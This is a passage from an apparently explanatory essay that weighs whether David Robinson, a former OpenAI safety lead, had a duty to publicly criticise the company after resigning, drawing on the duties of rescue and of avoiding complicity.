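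Robinson also hired a public relations firm, Spitfire Strategies, and said the decision to speak was entirely his own. Critics had already accused some departing researchers of joining a coordinated campaign to spread distrust of AI, which the researchers denied. Paid publicity doesn't make a warning less true, and someone who believes he has a duty to warn people should want them to hear him. Robinson repeated the charge a week later on American public radio, in an interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

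The duty to rescue only weakly supports the claim that he had to speak, because the incidents he cited were already public and his essay mainly added the judgement of someone well placed to make it. The duty to avoid complicity supports the claim more strongly. He was the main author of reports that helped the public to trust OpenAI's launches, so if he thought the company careless, each new report would have lent his credibility to a process he no longer believed in, even if every sentence in it was accurate. Resigning ended that, and in the essay he told readers of the earlier reports how far he now trusted the company. If he had also known of a hidden danger in a particular model, he would still have had a duty to report it to an official.
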